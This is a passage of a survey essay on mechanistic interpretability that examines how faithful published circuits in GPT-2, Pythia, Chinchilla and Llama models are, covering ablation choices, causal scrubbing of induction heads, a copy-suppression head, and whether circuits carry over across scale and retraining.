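- They left the role of the MLPs open. With all but the first removed, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.
- The induction heads pass on a position here, whereas earlier work had described them as predicting the next token. The team did not investigate how they do this.
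- For lack of time, they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads.

The researchers also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. A small set of heads again acted directly on the output, but some did not attend to either name, so the researchers suspected that the mechanism was more complicated. This is weak evidence that the choice of model mattered as well as the choice of task.

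### Faithfulness scores under other ablations

The 87% figure depends on decisions that the paper describes but that a reader could easily take for technicalities. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed those decisions one at a time. They found that:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With the token positions also specified, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
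- Replacing a head's output with its value on a single altered sentence, instead of an average over many, lowered the score.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit called for it, also lowered it.
- Averaging over more altered sentences raised it. The original study had used about seven per template.
- The score was higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second.

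The score above 100% worried Miller and colleagues most, because ablating connections at specified positions is the test that best matches the original hypothesis.

The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. One could equally calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The original method gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while the alternative gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 137.5%. The alternative also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts.

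Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Faithfulness varied widely between prompts. Some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the calculation divides by the full model's preference for one name over the other, which was close to zero on those prompts. Miller and colleagues criticised the original paper for leaving this variation out of its explanation, and found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits.

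Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation. Their best evidence comes from the tiny compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". A connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys the information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing.

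Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits by replacing activations with values from other inputs, but scored the results against the circuit that is correct when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues scored against the circuit that matched the ablation used in the search, ACDC and two rival methods, which they had adapted to search over connections, all recovered it perfectly. The algorithms' apparent failure came largely from this mismatch. This weakens the case for using simple tasks to check methods, since the correct circuit depends on the ablation even when the program is fully known.

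The same applies to the Mary-and-John task, where zero ablation would test everything involved in answering, including whatever leads the model to produce a name at all. Wang and colleagues used averages instead, which leave that part intact, so their 87% score measures only how the model selects between the names. The score is also hard to compare with those for other circuits, because no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues examined used the same method.

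### A separate circuit for each prompt

If faithfulness varies so much between prompts, the model may not handle them all the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues tested this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) by tracing each prompt separately.

The ACC++ method needs only a single run of the model. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and tries to explain why each attention head attends where it does. A head's attention to a token depends on a sum of contributions from earlier components, each written in a particular direction in the model's internal space. ACC++ estimates how much each contribution matters, then removes them in order of importance until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become the connections in the circuit. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads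 that supplied them. Because it requires no altered prompts or averages, it avoids some of the choices that Miller and colleagues found to matter, but the user still has to set the threshold.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts from the original 15 templates, with 100 for each template in each order of names. They grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first, and the wording made little difference. The pattern was nearly reversed in Pythia-160M, where the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

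The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components, including one of the original name movers, but that head receives quite different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which causes the name mover to attend to it. When the correct name comes first, that cue doesn't help, and the model relies on more general signs of repeated or parallel structure.

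I think this both supports and corrects the original finding. A quite different method recovered circuits that overlap heavily with those from patching, so the heads are unlikely to be an artefact of one technique. But the published circuit averages over at least two ways of finding the name. Wang and colleagues included both orders of names in their prompts and reported a single circuit for both.

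ACC++ also attaches a short description to each signal, written by one language model and checked by another. On a sample of 100 prompts, the descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description passes if it fits the text where the signal is strongest more reliably than it fits random text. Gemma is by far the largest of the three, so the figures are consistent with the worry that small models are easier to interpret, but three models from different families can't establish a trend. Like the original study, this one leaves a gap around the MLPs, because ACC++ does not trace what causes an MLP to supply a signal.

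### Prompts the model gets wrong

Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that the model answered correctly. This is a reasonable way to study how it succeeds, but it excludes its mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* examines those mistakes in GPT-2 small, using 300 prompts built from four templates and eight objects that one person might give another.

Most of the 61 failures involved a single object. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, or 93.3%. With the other seven objects, it failed on 19 of 255, or 7.5%. Researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable, so an average over all eight hides this difference.

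The study then looked for a cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. One feature was about 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones, and its existing label was "cryptographic keys". This suggested a neat explanation, in which the word "keys" triggers the wrong concept and disrupts the circuit. Three checks counted against it:

- Removing the feature did not help. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
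- A simple classifier predicted failures just as well from the model's raw internal values as from the 100 most relevant features.
- When the authors generated new sets of prompts with five different random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts, but this feature came top in only one of the five runs.

The authors kept the behavioural finding but dropped their explanation for it. Had they stopped before the checks, they would have had a striking statistic and a plausible label, enough to publish an account of a mechanism. The checks don't rule out a cause that involves several features or an earlier layer. Without the "keys" prompts, the number of features that distinguished failures from successes fell from 146 to five, and the authors could not clearly explain the remaining errors.

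The 79.7% accuracy in this study is compatible with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for ranking the right name above the wrong one. The later study required the model's next word to be the right name, so any other word counted as a failure. On some of the "keys" prompts, the model may therefore have ranked "Mary" above "John" but a third word above both. In those cases the circuit could have been working as described, and the failure would be in a part of the behaviour that the original metric didn't measure.

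## Induction heads and a copy-suppression head measured on ordinary text

The 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit also run on all the other text that GPT-2 small processes, and sentences about two people and a shop can't show what the heads do there. To find out, researchers can replace a component with their account of it, run the model on ordinary text, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They have done this in unusual detail for induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before, and for a copy-suppression head, which discourages repetition.

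### Loss recovered

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token before seeing it. Researchers average this over many tokens, and lower is better. Ablating a useful component raises the loss. Loss recovered is the share of this rise that disappears when researchers put their explanation in the component's place:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explanation) / (L_ablated − L_full)

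Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. Ablating one head raises the loss to 3.20, while replacing the head with a simple program that imitates it raises the loss to only 3.05. The program recovers (3.20 − 3.05) / (3.20 − 3.00), or 75%, of the loss added by ablation. A program that works as well as the real head scores 100%, one that works no better than ablation scores 0%, and one that raises the loss more than ablation has a negative score.

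Researchers seldom write such a program. They usually keep the head and remove the information that should be irrelevant if their explanation is right.

### Induction heads under causal scrubbing

If the current token appeared earlier in the text, strict induction predicts the token that followed it then. For example, suppose the surname "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has already mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs. Durs", the rule predicts "ley".

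In the standard account, a previous-token head in an early layer records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs", as one does in the Mary-and-John circuit. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find "ley" and copies the token itself, not just its position, to the output.

Redwood Research tested this account in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, using a method called causal scrubbing. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains, a hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain internal values could come from a different text without affecting the behaviour. The researcher replaces all of those values with values from other texts and checks whether the behaviour persists. This test is more demanding than ablating everything outside a circuit, because it also removes information inside the circuit that should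 be irrelevant if the explanation is correct.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the model's loss on passages of web text was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated passage, so an explanation would need to recover that increase of 0.053.

The team tested three inputs to the induction heads, the query, key and value, separately and then together. A head matches the query at the current position against the key at each earlier position, and copies the value from the positions that match. Under the standard account, the query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the preceding token. The team then revised this account five times.

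| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average influence of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats most of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
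| Adds exceptions for certain punctuation and short words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The account in diagrams of induction therefore recovers about a third of what these heads contribute. The heads use more context than the diagrams show. For instance, they may respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens match the earlier passage.

The team was not satisfied with the highest-scoring version, at 91%, because it gained accuracy by leaving parts of the model alone instead of explaining them. The next two versions made more specific claims and scored slightly lower. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood's paper on the method, recommends starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching the score. The last version has a list of exceptions for curly quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops, and the team calls it "clearly somewhat wrong".

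Errors in different parts of an explanation also appear to compound in the table. For the standard account, the product of the three separate scores is 36%, and the measured joint score is 35%. The product is within two points of the joint score in every other row. If the same pattern held for a mechanism with ten parts, an explanation that recovered 97% for each part would recover only 74% overall. Results from one small model can't establish that the pattern holds for larger mechanisms, but they are a reason to be cautious about assembling a large explanation from fairly good small ones.

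The team obtained these scores on favourable text, measuring loss only after tokens for which induction generally predicts better than statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. It did not pick individual passages where induction worked, but it reports that the recovered share falls when the test covers all tokens.

Some of the researchers who had proposed the standard account guessed its low score roughly correctly when the team described the experiment to them. They evidently knew that the account was incomplete, but a reader who had seen only the diagram might not.

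### A head that suppresses copying

The other head is L10H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). In the Mary-and-John circuit, it is one of the two negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to explain what the head does on text like GPT-2's training data.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" reports that head L10H7 mainly keeps the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, so "war" becomes the top prediction. More generally, when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score.

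This accounts for the head's strange behaviour on the Mary-and-John task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so L10H7 suppresses that prediction. The head has no special role in handling names, and on ordinary text it lowers the loss on average. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) later found something similar with facts. It studied heads that favour a known fact over a false statement in the prompt, and concluded that these heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening them could suppress correct facts as well.

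McDougall and colleagues used L10H7's weights to calculate what the head would do for every token in the vocabulary under simplified conditions. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token made the head attend to it more than to any other. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

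The paper measures how much of the head's work copy suppression explains, using an ablation designed to preserve only that behavior. At each position, the head can pass on information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and only the part that lowers each token's own score. The ablation replaces everything else with average values. The ablated head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

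### What the 77% covers

The 77% is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, although Nanda has described the figure as a share of loss recovered. McDougall and colleagues divided the divergence under their ablation by the divergence when they replaced the head's direct effect with its average, then subtracted the result from 1. An appendix gives two alternatives based on loss, in which the explanation recovers 82% of the average change, or only 45% if increases and decreases don't cancel out.

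The gap arises because L10H7 worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the average change is zero, even though the head affected both. The 82% is a reasonable measure of how much of the head's usefulness copy suppression explains, but the 45% is more relevant for predicting the head's effect on a particular token. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the output most, copy suppression accounted for more of the effect, 88% by the original measure.

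The 77% is also less impressive next to other heads' scores. When the team applied the same ablations to every head in the last three layers, L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. Most of these are not copy-suppression heads, so part of the score probably reflects how much the ablation leaves in place. A reader who assumes a wrong explanation would score 0% will overrate the result.

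The ablation also keeps the head's real attention to the tokens it allows through, so it doesn't test whether the researchers know how the head decides where to attend. Anthropic's later attribution graphs miss the same part of induction. The team tried a stricter version in which attention to each earlier token depended only on how strongly the model was predicting that token. This recovered 25%. Recovery rose to 61% when they let related words count, so that a prediction of "prison" could draw attention to "prisons", and fitted two adjustment numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Nanda, who supervised the project, has put the figure for the stricter explanation at 30–40%. None of these figures comes from simply adding a restriction to the 77% test, because the stricter version did not restrict what the head writes to the output.

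The team argues that the remaining errors are mostly copy suppression that its description failed to capture. The improved version differed noticeably from the real model in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than such words make up in general. This makes it less likely that the head has an entirely different function, but the researchers still lack a good account of when the head acts and how strongly.

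In the accompanying post *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing describe how they came to overestimate their understanding of the head's attention. For a long time, every experiment they ran agreed with the simple account, and only a direct intervention showed that it was inadequate. They developed the 77% ablation by finding cases that looked like copy suppression but that the ablation left out, and adjusting it until it included them. This tuning could inflate the result, although the final average covers all the sampled text, not just those cases.

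The 77% also depends on the choice of head. McDougall and colleagues looked at larger models and did not find another head as clean as L10H7. The figure is therefore close to a best case for explaining an attention head on ordinary text, and is poor evidence about the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small.

### How much an explanation needs to recover

Researchers disagree about whether such figures are encouraging. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated this in an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, were sceptical. Nanda defended the field but agreed that it had not yet produced much of practical use.

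Shlegeris denied that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads that the induction hypothesis explains well, and suggested that the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought this far too low and asked what the figure meant. Shlegeris guessed that a program performing strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss, which Greenblatt said fitted Redwood's results. The write-up's figure was 35%, but it came from tokens that favoured induction. Nanda argued that a trained network might have been incomprehensible throughout and that heads like these show it isn't, but did not claim that the heads do only induction.

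They had a similar exchange about a neuron that fires on French text. Shlegeris objected that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens to be useful only in French. Greenblatt added that a model can have many such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing, so much of the value of each may come from something not covered by the label "French". Nanda largely agreed.

The larger disagreement was about strong models. Shlegeris pointed out that an explanation could recover most of a model's performance without covering anything that makes the model clever. Even GPT-2 small achieves most of the improvement that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, makes over a model whose components all output their averages. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than about 98% of its performance on web text would perform no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor.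 On this view, an explanation that recovers 90% may cover grammar and common phrases but miss everything that could make a powerful model dangerous. Greenblatt put the necessary standard at around 99%, but called the calculation rough and said the numbers needed checking.

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted the conclusion. GPT-4 may get a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, in which case researchers could study those things directly. Nanda also thought the gist of a mechanism could be enough for many purposes, and expected models to consist largely of dull heuristics that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% almost unattainable.

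Part of the sceptics' argument is really about the baseline. The share that an explanation fails to recover is

(L_explanation − L_full) / (L_ablated − L_full)

In the invented example above, the explanation leaves 0.05 of loss unaccounted for, or 25% of the damage from ablation. If a cruder ablation had raised the loss to 3.50 instead of 3.20, the same 0.05 would be only 10% of the damage, and the explanation would score 90% without having improved. The effect is much larger for a whole model, because the usual baselines can't produce grammatical text. In practice, the choice of ablation can also change the loss under the explanation, since something has to fill the parts that the explanation omits.

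Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the number, and that they would still have to decide how high it should be. This is correct, but the rescaled number would at least make it harder to mistake success on grammar for success on GPT-4's distinctive abilities. Greenblatt preferred to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model to the same loss as the explanation gets. This seems the best of the proposals for a whole model, since it doesn't depend on how badly some ablation breaks the model. It is less suited to a single head. The 99% standard doesn't transfer directly to a single head either, because Greenblatt's estimate was for an explanation of an entire model, whereas the 77% concerns the direct effect of one head.

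Nanda also argued that ablation damages the model in ways unrelated to the explanation. It can change the overall scale of the internal values, bring in information from another text, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. There is good evidence for such side effects. On the Mary-and-John task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once "Mary" is predicted less strongly.

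Side effects can also make an explanation look better than it is. They lower the score when they raise the loss under the explanation, but increase it when they raise the loss under full ablation. Shlegeris also asked why anyone should blame the ablation before suspecting the explanation, and the two cases above mostly support suspecting the explanation first. In the induction study, the score rose from 35% to 89% as the team improved the hypothesis while using the same kind of swap. The score on the strict test of L10H7 rose similarly, from 25% to 61%. Missing pieces of the mechanism therefore caused most of the initial shortfall in the induction study and much of it for L10H7. Ablation damage could still account for some of the remaining shortfall. Greenblatt suggested reducing such damage by retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, but noted that this has its own difficulties.

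How good an explanation has to be depends on its purpose, and the two sides disagreed about this less than their percentages suggest. Nanda accepted that ruling out deception by listing every feature in a model would probably require something like 99.9%, and was pessimistic about that plan. By the time of a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda had moved from hoping for complete reverse-engineering to seeing the field as one useful tool among many. A partial explanation can be enough for more modest aims, such as predicting which harmless requests a model will refuse. Greenblatt was also open to using partial explanations this way, but wanted researchers to compare the results with simpler methods. If a mediocre explanation led to a useful result, Greenblatt would credit the result rather than the percentage.

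The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the dialogue that circuit work does not recover 99% of the loss with a meaningfully small circuit, even for pieces of behaviour. Shlegeris had proposed a test that would avoid much of the argument about percentages. Researchers would take a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and use the explanation to improve the small model enough to close 80% of the gap. Nanda suggested trying a version of this with hard multiple-choice questions, looking for a small circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage. Both agreed that someone would still have to explain the circuit's parts.

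## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B and the question of scale

Shlegeris's test needs a task that large models do far better than small ones. Few published circuits concern such a task, since most come from small models. If larger models do harder tasks with messier mechanisms, published circuits make language models look easier to understand than they are. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

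### A task that only the largest model could do

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four answers labelled A to D, and stops where the letter should come next. The team tested three sizes of Chinchilla, scoring them on the letter and, separately, on the text of the answer.

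| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to contain information about a few of the answers but can't convert it into letters. To check this, the team wrote questions that require no knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word fragment. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

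The models in most circuit papers of the time therefore could not do this task. In other ways, the task favoured circuit analysis. Lieberum and colleagues picked it partly because it is algorithmic, like the tasks on which circuit analysis had already worked. They also kept to six MMLU topics that Chinchilla does especially well on, expecting the circuit to be easier to find. They suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and not because the task is hard. Evidence from later models supports this. Llama-3.1 8B, only slightly larger than the Chinchilla that failed, answered most of the multiple-choice questions in *MIB*. The study is therefore a better test of whether the methods work in a very large network than of whether they work on a sophisticated behaviour.

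### How the heads pick a letter

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Because the components' outputs simply add up, the team could calculate from a single run how much each one directly favours the correct letter:

direct effect = (amount added to the correct letter's logit) − (average amount added to the logits of A, B, C and D)

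Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. The team then copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question, even though the 45 make up less than 1% of the components.

The heads fell roughly into four groups:

- Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's score.
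- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen a signal that is already there.

The correct-letter heads depend on earlier heads, the most important of which is in layer 24, that attend to the text of the right answer and pass information about it to the end of the prompt. Most likely the model selects an answer first and then looks up its letter. The team had thought the model might instead attach each label to its answer text and read the letter from there, much as an induction head would. But the correct-letter heads attend to the labels, and each label comes before its answer, so it can't contain information about that answer.

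The results were less tidy when the team patched components one at a time. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and almost all of the 45 had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. The team could not explain either result, though it suspected backup behaviour like that in the Mary-and-John circuit. Dropping components with little total effect would have been a sensible safeguard against false positives, but the team kept all 45 because of these unexpected results.

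### Changing the labels

Lieberum and colleagues complained that circuit studies usually show where information flows but not what it is, so nobody can predict what the circuit will do on other inputs. They tried to identify that information for the correct-letter heads.

These heads compare a query at the end of the prompt with a key at each label. The team collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions in which they varied most. The heads worked as well as before when the team kept only the top three directions. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D formed clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the matching corner.

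The team guessed that these dimensions represent "Nth item in an enumeration". If they do, a query for the second item should match the second label whatever it is, so the same three dimensions should still work when the labels change.

They still worked when the team changed the punctuation between answers or removed the introductory sentence. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the right directions but were weaker. With the numbers 1 to 4, the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. This last result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Chinchilla did badly on numbered answers.

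The more informative results, from the random letters, suggest that the heads respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the letters A to D themselves, perhaps because the model had rarely seen lists with scrambled labels. The team wrote a short program describing a correct-letter head, and conceded that its variable names were right only to a first approximation. The program would poorly predict how the head behaves on a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. As with the induction heads and L10H7, the simple description covers only part of what the heads do.

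### The knowledge behind the answer

The study explains how Chinchilla chooses a letter once it has an answer, but not how it finds the answer. Earlier computation has already identified the right text by the time the head in layer 24 attends to it, and Lieberum and colleagues left that earlier step to future work. They also set aside what makes the model reply with a letter at all, what the individual neurons in the 13 MLPs do, and what the heads do on ordinary text.

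Between 7 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy by answer text rose from 32% to 65%. That score doesn't depend on handling letters, so much of what the larger model gained was knowledge of the answers, which nobody analysed. An explanation of the letter step would not pass Shlegeris's test, since a small model that could match letters to answers would still not know most of the answers.

The Chinchilla study is still good evidence against the strongest worry about scale, that circuit methods stop working in large models. Standard techniques identified a small set of components with recognisable roles in a 70-billion-parameter network. The team called its results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and the work labour-intensive, which may help explain why so few others have tried circuit analysis at this size.

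### The same tasks across the Pythia models

A less demanding approach is to check whether findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data and saved at 154 points during training. The team searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, it measured only behaviour, because searching for circuits would have taken too much compute.

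The four tasks were the Mary-and-John task, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns (the model should refer to "Paul" as "he"). At each checkpoint, the team looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned each task after seeing similar amounts of text, and the relevant heads formed at about the same time. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. On the Mary-and-John task, the models also shared most of the steps described for GPT-2 small. Heads of the expected type generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each step, and more than 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. These shares stayed fairly steady through the rest of training.

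The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. Larger models also used more components, though the extra heads mostly duplicated existing roles. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the gendered-pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task.

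The mechanism also differed. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, unlike the larger models. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, but they hurt GPT-2 small on the same task by lowering the score of the right one.

With a share just above 50%, components of unknown type could do nearly as much, and Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm through training on only one of the four tasks. More importantly for selection effects, all four tasks came from earlier studies. The team chose them because they were simple enough for small models and because earlier work gave clues about the mechanism. All but the smallest model learned them about equally well, so the larger models had no obvious need for a new method. The result supports generalising a known circuit from a small Pythia model to a larger one. It offers little guidance on behaviours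 that appear only in large models, which the team thought might well show different trends.

### Retraining the same model

Even models of the same size can differ internally. Two copies of the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting values, can perform equally well but distribute the computation differently among their components. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single point in training. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, readers usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium or in a retrained copy. Biderman, who also worked on the Pythia study, and colleagues conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron is at the wrong level of detail, and that a scientific account should describe whatever persists across such changes.

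Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. A researcher who studies one model and draws conclusions about language models in general is generalising from a sample, but nobody has defined the population or said what a representative sample would look like. The available models can't serve as one, since companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. Trott also asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit, and proposes five kinds of correspondence:

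- **Function:** the components do the same job.
- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit in the same layer or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Only function is probably strictly necessary, in Trott's view, but agreement on the others should increase confidence that a finding will generalise.

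Trott then tested the idea on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Measured on sentences from ten English stories, these heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens in nearly every run. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly their best head attended to the preceding token over training. The heads' location was much less regular, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott chose these heads because they are simple and useful enough that most models should have them, so this is close to the easiest possible case. The experiment also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

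In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models from scratch, 50 times each for the smaller ones and five times each for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched every head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and heads matched less closely on longer prompts.

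This is awkward for circuit research because in later layers the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's performance, although the correlations were small and noisy. Training with AdamW, a common algorithm that limits the growth of the weights, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable with almost no change in performance. The running sum that the heads add to was more stable than the heads themselves, but the comparison is rough because the team measured its similarity differently. The results fit the Pythia findings, in which the roles persist while the heads that fill them change. But Bali and colleagues did not look for circuits in the retrained copies, so their results don't show that a given circuit would survive retraining.

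### Larger open models since 2025

Open models far larger than GPT-2 small are now available, but most direct searches for circuits still use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, according to Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They cite the Chinchilla study as an exception. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons to expect trouble at 70 billion parameters and above: components can combine in many more ways, superposition may be more severe, and each output may depend on more heads.

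Shao and colleagues tried to avoid searching the larger model for each new task. They scored every head and MLP in a small model by its importance to a task, then trained a mapping to convert these scores into predictions about a larger model's components. The mapping improved when the predicted circuit reproduced the larger model's output. The six tasks came from *MIB*. The multiple-choice results below show faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained mapping scored 0.25 to 0.28.

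| Small model → larger model | Best predicted circuit | Circuit from a direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 |

In the top row, the prediction matched only a weak standard, because the direct search did unusually badly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the Mary-and-John task in the same model, the direct search scored 0.28, barely better than the untrained mapping. Shao and colleagues suggest that search methods give cleaner results in smaller models. That may be true in general, but it doesn't fit the multiple-choice scores, where the direct search did far better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama than on the 3-billion one. In the other five rows, the small model's circuit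 was a poor substitute for searching the larger model.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, with circuits in 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models sharing 67% to 82% of their connections, depending on the task. These figures deserve caution because the method first pairs features whose activity is correlated, and pairing them too loosely would raise the overlap.

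Size may not be the main thing that makes a model hard to analyse. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that attention design was a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit was than parameter count. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and failed clearly when ablated. In models of similar size with ordinary attention, circuits were spread out and varied with the input. Six models are too few to rule out other differences between model families as the cause. If the finding holds, GPT-2 and Pythia, the small models researchers study most, may be harder to analyse in this respect than some larger, newer models, because both use ordinary attention.

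None of this work addresses long outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists behaviours that unfold over many generated tokens among the open challenges of scaling, though it describes these challenges as "not fundamental barriers".

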